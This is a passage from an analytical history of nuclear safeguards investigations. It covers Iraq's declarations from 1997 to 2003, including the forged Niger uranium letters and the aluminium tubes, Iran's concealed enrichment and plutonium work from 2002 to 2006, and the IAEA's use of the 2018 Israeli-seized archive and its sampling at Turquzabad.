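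Iraq could fairly ask why the agency was still inquiring into details if the overall picture was already coherent. Blix himself had told the Board in June 1997 that further inquiry had reached the point of diminishing returns, and no one had said in advance which answers would be enough.

But Iraq kept making false statements after it had submitted the "final" version. In May 1997 its officials told the IAEA that Iraq's intelligence service had no part in secret purchases for the nuclear programme. After inspectors showed them documents proving that it had, the officials came back and said the service's role had been so small that they had forgotten it. In its paper, written four months later, the Directorate asserted that Iraq had never had a concealment strategy, although Iraqi troops had buried calutrons in the desert. Blix had already told Rashid in 1996 that the revelations of the previous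 August had shaken confidence in anything Iraq said.

A dispute over a summary chapter shows how little trust was left. In May 1997 the IAEA asked Iraq to add a summary of what the programme had achieved by the end. Iraq refused, saying that the text already gave the details and that a summary would be speculative and start new arguments. That November the agency still had five open matters, and it noted that Iraq had called them closed without giving grounds (UN, 1997). Iraq wrote the summary in the spring of 1998, and the IAEA found it consistent with its coherent picture of the programme. The refusal had therefore delayed the summary by a year without protecting anything that the agency could identify.

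On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended cooperation. It still let inspectors visit the sites it regularly declared and take environmental samples, but it closed all other sites to them and told its staff not to answer questions about the old programme.

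## Iraq 2002–2003: a largely accurate denial that was not believed

UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Nuclear inspectors had been out of the country for almost four years, apart from a yearly check on uranium under seal. On 7 December Iraq declared that it had abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in April 1991 and had not resumed it. The United States and Britain did not believe this and invaded Iraq the following March. After the war, American investigators found that the denial was largely true.

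The nuclear declaration filled seven volumes. Six of them, mostly in English, covered the years before 1991, and the seventh, largely in Arabic, covered 1991 to 2002. In its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration" (CAFCD)*, the IAEA compared the first six volumes with the text Iraq had submitted in 1998 and found many clarifications, but no new documents on the open questions about weapon design and centrifuges. It also found that Iraq's account of 1991 to 1998 agreed with the results of the agency's own monitoring in those years.

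For the years after 1998, the agency had little except satellite images to compare the declaration with, so it treated Iraq's claim that nothing important had changed since then as the main open question and sent inspectors to check it. By 17 March 2003 they had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). They drove radiation detectors about 8,000 km around the country and sampled its main rivers. The river survey detected radioisotopes that Iraq was using legally in medicine, which confirmed that the method was sensitive. The inspectors found no evidence of a revived weapons programme.

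Foreign governments had also made specific allegations, the two most important being that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger and that it wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The declaration listed the uranium Iraq had bought between 1979 and 1982 but did not address whether it had tried to import more after 1991. It apparently discussed the tubes only in the part on missiles.

### The Niger letters

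In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium sale. One contained what the service called the verbatim text of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons of yellowcake (concentrated uranium ore). In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers about the deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted they were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them critically for months. President George W. Bush referred to African uranium in his January 2003 State of the Union address, citing the British government. The United States gave the papers to the IAEA the following month. This account comes from the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a US presidential inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq.

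The agency quickly concluded that they were forgeries. It compared their form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from the government of Niger. Some errors were evident without a comparison. One paper referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision as its authority. The documents also contained misspelled words, wrong titles for officials and government bodies, and faults in the letterhead and stamps. Sources told CNN (2003) that a letter dated October 2000 was on the paper of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. They described the president's supposed signature on another letter as "childlike".

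Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as IAEA director general, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo written four days later, did not dispute this and said that the United States had expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over. In April the CIA recalled the three original reports.

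Exposing the forgery removed the evidence for this sale, but as the IAEA pointed out, it did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. One weaker piece of evidence came from a former prime minister of Niger, who had told a US envoy that in June 1999 an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean uranium, and said he had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

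### The aluminium tubes

According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), Iraq's military procurement organisation secretly asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 tubes in 2000. The order went through a Jordanian company to a manufacturer in China, which shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001. Jordan seized them. The tubes were 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick, and were made of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6.

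The CIA believed that Iraq intended the tubes as centrifuge rotors, which must be strong, precisely made cylinders. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence" of this. Iraq said they were bodies for 81 mm artillery rockets, which it was copying from an Italian design. The US Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, also thought rockets more likely. The comparison below draws on the WMD Commission and on an Energy Department assessment quoted by Leading to War.

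| | As centrifuge rotors | As rocket bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough to be usable | Already used in Iraq's rockets and in those of 14 other countries |
| Diameter, 81 mm | Usable, but too small to work well | Exact match |
| Wall, 3.3 mm | About three times too thick | Exact match |
| Tolerances | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges | Tighter than seemed necessary |

Because the tubes were so narrow, each centrifuge made from them would have separated little uranium. Iraq's prototype from before the Gulf War could separate four or five times as much. A plant built from the tubes would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Machinists would also have had to thin the walls to a third of their thickness, and it would have made little sense to pay for precise tubes and then remachine them so heavily.

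The tolerances were the strongest argument against the rocket explanation. Inspectors tested it against Iraq's design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. ElBaradei reported in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, and a series of committees changed the specifications to try to improve the rockets. Iraq's request for an anodised coating, which protects against corrosion, also had an ordinary explanation. According to the IAEA, Iraq said that it had imported 160,000 uncoated tubes in 1988 and 1989, and that poor storage and weather had ruined all but about 20,000.

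The CIA had a technical case. Iraq had once worked on a centrifuge with aluminium walls more than 3 mm thick, and the CIA argued that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor. A contractor also spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute. But the Energy Department replied that nobody had ever taken the old design beyond a pilot plant, and a test showing that a tube can serve as a rotor does not show that Iraq wanted the tubes for that purpose.

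The US Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing 81 mm rocket, even though the Energy Department had published them in 2001. Iraq had also declared in 1996 that it used the same alloy for that rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq's was copied from. The CIA refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

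Iraq's secrecy also looked suspicious. The middleman said the tubes were for making car flanges and pulleys, while a book passage reproduced by National Review mentions race-car components. But UN sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing the tubes in this way for any purpose, so it had as much reason to lie if they were for rockets as if they were for centrifuges.

The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, partly because of the reports about African uranium. The other agencies gave those reports little weight. The joint estimate therefore concealed how little the agencies agreed on the evidence.

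### What investigators found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, had access to captured documents and could question senior scientists. *Nuclear*, a volume of its 2004 report, concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily decayed. The group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The only offer of uranium it discovered came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned him down, citing sanctions.

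The group judged that rockets best explained the tubes, although some details did not fit. Iraq had previously made rockets from less precise tubes, and just before the war it was accepting inferior domestically made tubes while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed these discrepancies to bureaucratic momentum. Engineers under pressure to improve the rockets' accuracy had tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong.

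Iraqi scientists had an obvious motive to deny weapons work, and looters had damaged many sites before investigators reached them. But the captured papers supported the scientists' denials, and the US government had strong reasons to want evidence of such work.

The declaration was still incomplete. Iraq had never given inspectors all the centrifuge documents it had received from German engineers, and the former head of the centrifuge programme had kept banned papers and components, apparently against orders. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam hoped to eventually develop a nuclear capability. This did not make the declaration false, because Iraq had to declare its activities and holdings, not Saddam's ambitions.

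### Why the denial did not persuade

US intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's programme before the Gulf War, and analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. The WMD Commission found that they had reversed the burden of proof, requiring Iraq to show it had no weapons. They also treated contradictory evidence as further deception. When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story".

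A simple calculation shows how little a known liar's denial is worth. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about Iraq. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme. If it has none, it will certainly deny having one. If it has one, it will deny it with probability d. Inspectors then search and find nothing. They would miss a real programme with probability m, and they never report one that isn't there. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the programme exists is then

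P = dm / (1 + dm)

Before any inspection, m is 1.

| | d | m | Chance of a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial by a country that usually confesses | 0.20 | 1 | 17% |
| Denial by a habitual liar | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| The liar's denial, then a search that would probably find a programme | 0.95 | 0.3 | 22% |
| The liar's denial, then a search that would probably miss it | 0.95 | 0.9 | 46% |

The liar's denial lowers the analyst's estimate by only one percentage point, even if it is true, because he would have said almost the same thing if he were guilty. The search is much more informative, but only to someone who thinks it could have found a hidden programme. The last row describes analysts who believed that Iraq could hide almost anything. Their belief had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a large programme in the 1980s. But inspectors in the 1980s could enter only a few declared places,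 while by 2003 they could go anywhere without warning.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq had also secretly destroyed equipment and documents that might have helped it, without inspectors present. Baute calls this its "most damaging concealment action". A material balance counts destruction as a removal, but without records or witnesses the missing items remain unaccounted for. The damage was greatest for chemical and biological weapons. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, as saying it "must assume" that certain quantities were unaccounted for unless it received evidence to the contrary.

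Inspectors could not always verify Iraq's declarations, even with good records. Iraq declared that it had mixed 32 tonnes of HMX into industrial explosives, mainly for quarrying. HMX is a high explosive that can also be used in nuclear weapons. Inspectors checked the records and found nothing to contradict this account, but they could not measure how much HMX Iraq had used because the explosives had been detonated.

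### The case for suspicion

Supporters of military action argued that an innocent government would have done far more to clear itself. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the Security Council's meeting on 7 March, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said that Iraq had made its limited progress only because a large army was at its borders. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said that fabricating falsehoods might take time, but "the truth took only seconds to tell".

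They had evidence for this view. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, was disappointed that the declaration contained no new documents. Iraq had recently named many of the people who took part in the 1991 destruction, and he reasoned that it must also have records of how much they destroyed. UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on its terms. In January inspectors had found about 2,000 pages, mostly on laser physics and uranium enrichment, at the home of a former nuclear employee. The IAEA wrote that month that Iraq's cooperation "could and should be more proactive".

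These were good reasons to keep inspecting and to doubt Iraq's account of its chemical and biological weapons, but they were weaker evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq had given the IAEA prompt access to every site the agency asked to see, more than 7,000 pages of documents and a list of 430 key staff. The papers from the employee's house concerned work before 1991 and did not change the agency's conclusions. Straw's argument also depended on listeners recognising the truth when they heard it. Iraq had told the truth about its rockets in 1996, but US analysts took the same explanation for a lie when Iraq repeated it.

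On 13 March the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that judgements of Iraq's compliance might depend less on evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked. The IAEA expected to need another two to three months to give credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its programme, and said some uncertainty would remain even then. It withdrew its inspectors on 17 March because war was about to begin.

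## Iran 2002–2006: missing uranium gas, particles and plutonium dates

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei asked Iran about them the next month and arranged an October visit, but did not get there until 21 February 2003. At Natanz he saw two centrifuge plants under construction, one a pilot plant for about 1,000 machines and the other a main plant for more than 50,000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), published that June, was the first in a series of reports on the investigation with almost the same title.

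Building the plants in secret did not in itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran was still following the original 180-day rule for design information, and it said no uranium had reached Natanz. It accepted the stricter 1992 rule on 26 February 2003.

Iranian officials told ElBaradei's team that centrifuge development had begun about five years earlier, had relied on published information and computer simulation, and had never involved uranium. If that was true, Iran was building a plant for 50,000 centrifuges without having tested any centrifuge with uranium.

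### The missing gas

By then the IAEA had evidence of undeclared uranium. After repeated enquiries, a supplier state had confirmed selling Iran about 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) and 400 kg of uranium dioxide in 1991. Centrifuges enrich UF6, which turns to gas when warmed. The supplier was China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

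Iran acknowledged the purchase in February 2003 but said it had not needed to report it, because the total was below one "effective kilogram". This unit weights uranium by its enrichment, and one effective kilogram of natural uranium is 10 tonnes. The shipment contained about 1.3 tonnes of uranium, or 0.13 effective kilograms, so Iran was right that it fell below the threshold. But the threshold only determines whether a state must notify the IAEA before an import. A state has to report uranium this pure in any quantity.

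Iran had stored the UF6 in one large cylinder and two small ones. In March, inspectors noticed that a small cylinder was lighter than declared, and 1.9 kg turned out to be missing. Officials blamed leaking valves, and said in April that they had noticed the leaks only a year before. They later added that the cylinders had stood in a place where summer temperatures reached 55°C. Heat could make a leak worse, since solid UF6 turns to vapour at about 56°C at normal pressure. But escaping UF6 reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium on nearby surfaces, so on 18 August inspectors tested the explanation by taking samples where the cylinders had been.

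The missing gas was less than 0.2 per cent of the UF6 Iran had bought. It contained about 9 grams of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kg in a significant quantity. That was far too little for a weapon, but enough to test whether a centrifuge worked. In June, the IAEA's centrifuge specialists had examined the programme and recognised the Natanz machines as an early European design. They judged that nobody could have reached that level from open sources and simulation without testing the process with UF6, according to the IAEA's report of August 2003.

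That month Iran changed its account of the programme's history. It now said it had decided in 1985 to develop centrifuges and had received drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987. It still denied having put UF6 into a centrifuge before June 2003.

In a letter dated 21 October, Iran gave up the denial and admitted testing centrifuges with UF6 in 1999 and 2002 at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop belonging to its atomic energy organisation. Officials then explained that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kg, and the IAEA reported in November that they had invented the leak to conceal this.

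The admission did not explain the contamination in the storage room. In February 2004 Iran attributed it to other leaking bottles, which had held UF6 made by its own scientists in the early 1990s. The IAEA still considered a leak technically implausible but had no other information to pursue.

### Uranium that Iran had declared lost

Iran was also building a plant at Esfahan to produce UF6 from concentrated ore. Between February and July 2003, it repeatedly said that it had never tested the hardest chemical steps with uranium, even in a laboratory, because it had a foreign supplier's drawings and test reports. IAEA experts found this odd, since Iran had thoroughly tested the easier steps.

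In July, analysts found depleted UF4 mixed with natural UF4 in waste from a Tehran laboratory. The UF4 from China was natural, so someone must have made the depleted UF4 from other material. Iran had imported 50 kg of depleted uranium dioxide in 1977, and in 1998 it told the IAEA that it had lost 13.1 kg of this during work on reactor fuel.

On 19 August, Iran admitted that its chemists had used some of the "lost" uranium to make UF4. In October it admitted that between 1981 and 1993 they had made kilogram quantities of practically every compound needed to convert ore into UF6. Another 6.9 kg of the "lost" dioxide had gone into targets for secret plutonium experiments.

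Declaring the uranium lost allowed Iran to use it elsewhere while its accounts still balanced. The deception failed because the depleted uranium differed in isotopic composition from the natural uranium that Iran admitted using in the laboratory.

Iran had also turned 377 kg of the Chinese UF4 into uranium metal in 113 experiments. The IAEA pointed out that neither Iran's light-water reactors nor its planned heavy-water reactors needed metal fuel. Iran said the metal could serve as radiation shielding and that it had once considered building a type of reactor that used it. In October it disclosed that the metal was also meant to supply a secret programme to enrich uranium with lasers.

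In May 2003 Iran denied doing any laser enrichment. That same month its staff dismantled a pilot laser enrichment plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, and Iran did not let inspectors visit until August. After Iran admitted the work in October, the IAEA measured uranium from the plant at about 1 per cent uranium-235, consistent with the 0.8 per cent that Iran then declared.

### Enriched particles at Natanz and Kalaye

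Between March and June 2003, inspectors took swipe samples at the Natanz pilot plant to record its condition before any uranium went in. The laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA told Iran on 11 June. At the time, Iran maintained that it had never enriched uranium to any level.

Inspectors also tried to take samples at Kalaye Electric. Iran refused them entry in February, let them see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not allow sampling until August. By then builders had considerably altered one of the buildings. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage area into a laboratory for non-destructive testing. The IAEA's November 2004 report described the work as an attempt to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material there. Staff had moved the equipment to another company's premises, so inspectors never saw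 how it had been arranged.

Some evidence survived the renovation. In September, the IAEA told Iran that the August samples contained HEU and low enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

Single-particle analysis can show more than whether a surface has been near enriched uranium. UF6 that escapes from a centrifuge forms solid grains with the same enrichment as the gas. A plant enriches gas in stages, so grains from different stages differ in enrichment. If analysts measure many grains separately, the results may cluster around a few enrichment levels, each pointing to a particular stage or batch.

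Uranium-236 can help distinguish the sources of grains with the same enrichment. Many of the grains found in Iran had elevated levels of it, a sign of uranium recycled from used reactor fuel. Iran's Chinese UF6 contained natural uranium, so enriching it could not have produced those grains. They came either from a foreign plant that had used recycled uranium or from recycled uranium that Iran had not declared.

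Analysts also looked for the depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind. For a plant fed with natural uranium, the ratio of waste to product is

W/P = (product − feed) / (feed − waste)

where the terms on the right are percentages of uranium-235. If the product is 54 per cent and the waste 0.3 per cent, the ratio is (54 − 0.71) / (0.71 − 0.3), or about 130. Every kilogram of product leaves about 130 kg of depleted uranium, so a complete enrichment plant should contain plenty of depleted dust.

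The IAEA took about 300 samples at places connected with the centrifuge programme. By November 2004 the main groups of particles were as follows.

| Uranium-235 content | Where inspectors found it | Fit with contamination from imported parts |
|---|---|---|
| Various levels up to about 70 per cent, with hardly any depleted uranium | Imported parts, Kalaye and its balancing machines | Good |
| About 54 per cent | Many particles on imported parts and on rotors assembled from them; some at Kalaye and Natanz | Good |
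| About 36 per cent | Kalaye, mostly in one room, and balancing machines moved from there | Weak |
| Low enriched | Imported and Iranian-made parts | Uncertain |

In August 2003 Iran said the HEU had arrived on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, so it had to abandon its claim that the programme was entirely its own work. It later listed the imports, which included parts for 500 centrifuges delivered in 1994 and 1996 by a clandestine network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme.

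Most of the HEU evidence fitted the explanation. If the parts came from the upper stages of a foreign plant, where the gas was already highly enriched, they would carry HEU and very little depleted uranium. The particles enriched to about 36 per cent were harder to explain. At Kalaye they were much more common than particles at other enrichment levels, and the IAEA did not list imported parts among the places where it had found them. Information from the supplying country also indicated that not all the HEU came from that country.

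The low enriched particles were also ambiguous because Iran's own tests could have produced some of them. Iran said that its centrifuges had never enriched uranium above 1.2 per cent. The IAEA also thought that equipment used to test both foreign and Iranian parts might have spread contamination between them.

The IAEA could not determine where the HEU came from using samples from Iran alone, so it compared results with the country, unnamed in its reports, that had made most of the parts. The 2005 *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* credited Pakistan with "active cooperation" and said that the analysis tended to support a foreign origin for most of the HEU.

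Inspectors also sampled a warehouse abroad where, Iran said, the network had stored the parts before delivery, and found no nuclear material. This did not disprove Iran's account, because the building had since changed owners and been renovated, and the network had kept most of the parts in their original packing. In December 2005 inspectors sampled a centrifuge that the network had supplied to another country. The IAEA reported in February 2006 that these results also supported Iran's explanation for most of the HEU, but the agency still could not account for some of the HEU or for the low enriched particles.

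The particles therefore exposed a false account of where the centrifuges came from, but they never showed that Iran had made HEU. If the IAEA had treated its first result as proof of secret HEU production, it would probably have been wrong.

### Plutonium that seemed too young

Iran's October letter also disclosed that scientists in Tehran had separated plutonium. Iran said they irradiated about 7 kg of uranium dioxide in a research reactor, processed 3 kg of it and stopped the experiments in 1992. Officials later changed that date to 1993. On 8 November 2003 inspectors sampled the plutonium, which was stored as a solution in two bottles. The entire contents of one bottle had leaked out.

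Iran had declared micrograms of plutonium, but the IAEA estimated about 100 milligrams. Iran redid its calculation with corrected data and accepted the IAEA's figure in May 2004. Even 100 milligrams is 1/80,000 of a significant quantity.

A glove box that inspectors understood to have been used in the work contained plutonium with more plutonium-240 than the solution. They inferred that plutonium with another history had been in the box. A similar mismatch had exposed North Korea's declaration in the same way. The samples also contained too much americium-241.

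Iran said the box came from a laboratory where staff had made smoke detectors between 1982 and 1984, using americium bought abroad. It said staff moved the box to the plutonium building in 1990, but only for training. The americium could explain both anomalies, because manufacturers extract it from old reactor plutonium and a little of the plutonium may remain in it.

The smoke detectors did not explain why the plutonium solution appeared younger than the 12 to 16 years Iran had declared. If analysts date plutonium by its americium content, as they did in North Korea, stray americium makes it look older. In August 2004 the IAEA explained its dating method to Iranian officials, who repeated that they had separated no plutonium since 1993. Inspectors took new samples on 15 September, and the preliminary results again suggested that the plutonium could have been separated after 1993.

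The repeat made a mishandled sample or a chance laboratory error less likely. It could not rule out a mistaken assumption in the dating method or a chemical change in the bottles, because either would have affected both sets of samples.

Inspectors therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the solution's age. They brought to Vienna several metal discs carrying plutonium that Iran said came from the same solution. The plutonium on eight of the discs had a significantly lower proportion of plutonium-240 than the solution did. In August 2005 they also measured some of the uranium targets that Iran had irradiated but never processed, and found that the targets had spent longer in the reactor than Iran's figures implied. Iran sent the IAEA an explanation for the targets in February 2006.

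These disagreements did not end in proof of later plutonium work. In August 2007 the IAEA found Iran's statements about the dates, quantities and types of material consistent with the agency's findings, as IRNA (2007), Iran's state news agency, reported. The IAEA had questioned one date for almost four years before accepting it.

### The "full picture" and its omissions

Iran wrote the October letter under a deadline set by the IAEA's Board of Governors. On 12 September 2003 the Board had given Iran until the end of October to fully declare its enrichment imports and cooperate on the open questions. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote that the government had decided to provide "a full picture of its nuclear activities".

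By then Iran had changed its account of nearly every sensitive part of the programme.

| Subject | Iran's earlier account | Evidence against it | Account by the end of October 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of centrifuge work | About 1997, using open sources | Experts recognised a European design | 1985, with foreign drawings from about 1987 |
| Missing UF6 | Leaking valves | Experts said the programme must have tested UF6 | Centrifuge tests in 1999 and 2002 |
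| Making UF4 and UF6 | No laboratory tests | Depleted UF4 in waste | Unreported experiments from 1981 to 1993 |
| Laser enrichment | None | Unexplained metal production and suspicious imported equipment | Experiments with undeclared uranium metal |

The plutonium experiments fit this pattern of denial and discovery less closely, because Iran disclosed the plutonium before inspectors had identified any. Inspectors had found depleted uranium in the reactor's hot cells, but Iran suggested that it came from imported shielding containers, and the IAEA had agreed that this was possible.

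Iran's letter was still incomplete. In December 2003, inspectors at Karaj found two mass spectrometers that it had not mentioned. Iran acknowledged using them to analyse samples for the laser programme. In January 2004, in reply to another enquiry, it admitted that it also had drawings of the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge than the P-1 design at Natanz. ElBaradei called the omission of the P-2 drawings and related work "a matter of serious concern", a phrase the IAEA (2004) quoted in its June report.

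Iran said it had planned to declare the P-2 work later, under the Additional Protocol. The excuse was weak because the letter was supposed to cover all of Iran's nuclear activities and the Board had asked specifically about enrichment.

Iran's account of the P-2 work was also hard to believe. Iran said it received the drawings in about 1995 but did nothing with them until it hired a private contractor in 2002. The contractor said he had never seen the design before, yet he soon replaced its steel rotor with a shorter carbon-composite one. He made seven rotors, but had asked a European middleman about buying 4,000 magnets and hinted at much larger orders. He said he did this to attract the supplier and get a good price. The contract and his report, which Iran handed over in October 2004, seemed to confirm what he had done in 2002 and 2003, but they did not rule out work on the design in the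 previous seven years.

Inspectors also found in the research reactor's operating records that scientists had irradiated bismuth between 1989 and 1993. This produces polonium-210, an ingredient of the initiator that Iraq's weapon designers had worked on. Iran did not have to report the bismuth, because it is not nuclear material. Iran said the aim was to make long-lasting batteries for uses such as spacecraft. The IAEA found nothing that contradicted this but remained doubtful, partly because polonium-210 has a half-life of only 138 days and such batteries have few uses.

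### Iran's case

Iran argued that it had failed to report lawful work, which it had kept quiet because other countries were trying to stop it. Ali Akbar Salehi, its representative at the IAEA, told reporters that sanctions had forced Iran to act "very discreetly" for 25 years (PBS NewsHour, 2003). He also said Iran could not name the country its contaminated equipment came from, because it had bought the equipment through intermediaries. President Mohammad Khatami blamed the concealment on American efforts to stop the programme and impose sanctions (Dawn, *Iran has complaints over IAEA report*, 2003). Iran called the violations trivial (PBS NewsHour, *Iran Had Secret Nuclear Program but No Weapons, U.N. Agency Finds*, 2003).

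Parts of this argument are sound. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons permits enrichment for peaceful purposes, and Iran had real trouble buying equipment. The foreign contract for the Esfahan plant fell through in 1997, and a laser supplier could not get export licences for some goods. Iran might reasonably have feared that anything it told the IAEA would lead other governments to press its remaining suppliers. The quantities were also small, and in November 2003 the IAEA said it had no evidence linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme.

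But fear of sanctions could not excuse Iran from reporting nuclear material. That fear also explains the original secrecy better than it explains what Iran did in 2003. By March of that year, the IAEA knew about Natanz and the Chinese uranium. Inventing a leak and rebuilding Kalaye could still hide that Iran had already enriched uranium, but not that it had a centrifuge programme. A government might have done this to conceal a weapons programme, or only to avoid admitting an earlier breach.

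### The findings of 2005 and 2006

Inspectors had better access after October 2003. Iran signed the Additional Protocol that December and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it. By November 2004 the IAEA was treating the uranium conversion and laser work as matters for routine follow-up, but it was still investigating the origin of the particles and the extent of the centrifuge programme.

On 24 September 2005 the Board found that Iran's past failures and breaches constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It based the finding on the failures listed in the November 2003 report, so the IAEA did not have to explain every particle or decide whether Iran wanted a bomb. The Board also asked for access to people, purchasing records and military workshops beyond what even the Additional Protocol required, according to an IAEA report that Annan forwarded in *Letter dated 6 February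 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006).

That autumn, Iran showed inspectors more than 60 documents that it said came from the supply network. A 15-page paper among them described how to turn UF6 into metal and cast enriched uranium into hemispheres, a shape used in weapon components. It gave no dimensions. Iran said the network had supplied the paper without being asked, and refused to give the IAEA a copy.

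Iran's explanation was plausible because inspectors knew that the network had possessed the same document, and they had seen similar ones in another country. Iran's experiments with uranium metal also did not appear to have followed the document's instructions. But the only record Iran produced of the network's original 1987 offer was one handwritten page, and the IAEA could not establish everything the network had offered or delivered.

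On 4 February 2006 the Board asked ElBaradei to report the case to the UN Security Council. Two days later Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In its report of 27 February, the IAEA said it had accounted for all the nuclear material Iran had declared and had seen no diversion to weapons. But after three years of investigation, it still could not rule out undeclared material or activities. Iran made the broader claim, in a letter quoted by the IAEA (2006) in April, that nuclear materials "have been declared to the Agency and have been accounted for".

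## Iran 2018–2026: a seized archive and uranium at undeclared sites

In December 2015 the IAEA's Board of Governors closed its inquiry into whether Iran had once worked on a nuclear weapon. Five months earlier, in a deal with six governments called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran had accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Iran was about to resume applying the Additional Protocol. In its final assessment, the agency judged that Iran had made a coordinated effort towards a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but had not got beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. Iran denied making any such effort.

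On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of the records of Iran's Amad Plan, a project to build five nuclear warheads of about 10 kilotons each for delivery by missile. The records included memos, drawings, photographs and plans for test sites. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented them on television on 30 April and said there were 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs. According to the records, officials ended Amad in 2003 but planned to continue some of the work in other institutions.

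Iranian officials called the archive a fabrication. Israel gave material to the IAEA and allied intelligence services, and let journalists and a group of Harvard researchers read selected documents. The US government judged the archive authentic. The papers agreed with documents about the same project that several governments had given the IAEA years earlier. That agreement is limited evidence of authenticity, because a forger who knew the earlier documents could have matched them. The archive's size is stronger evidence, because inventing tens of thousands of consistent pages would be very difficult. But Israel chose which documents outsiders saw, so even readers who thought every page was genuine could not tell what it had left out.

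### Papers as a lead, particles as evidence

The IAEA had good reason not to rely on papers from a foreign intelligence service. It had exposed the Niger letters as forgeries in 2003, and Israel was openly hostile to Iran. But when the papers named a site, inspectors could test the claim by taking samples there. If the claim that Iran had processed uranium at a site were invented, inspectors would have no reason to expect processed uranium there. They could collect the samples themselves and keep them in their own custody, so the result would not depend on Israel's honesty.

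Particles cannot show what the uranium was for, so the agency still relied on documents to determine that. Its findings about the presence of uranium are therefore more secure than its findings about the purpose of the work.

According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), the IAEA resumed an investigation in 2019 that it had paused in 2015. It asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities and came to focus on four places. The IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, sets out its case for each.

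### Turquzabad

Netanyahu told the UN in September 2018 that Iran was using Turquzabad, a warehouse district on the edge of Tehran, to hide equipment and material from its secret nuclear programme. From early November, commercial satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there. Inspectors took samples the following February.

Laboratories found several kinds of uranium in the surviving dust. Some particles were processed natural uranium, which the IAEA calls "anthropogenic" to distinguish it from uranium that occurs naturally in soil. Others were slightly depleted, and some were low enriched and contained uranium-236, a sign of recycled fuel. Iran's imported centrifuge parts had also carried low enriched particles, so stored equipment could be one source. The IAEA concluded that shipping containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment,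 or both.

Iran answered in a note of 3 June 2025, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran described Turquzabad as an ordinary industrial area with depots for detergents, food, textiles, tyres and scrap metal. It said a tenant had altered the ground slightly because the landlord wanted this done before the property changed hands. Iran also said sabotage was the only explanation it could offer for the origin of uranium enriched to as much as 18 per cent.

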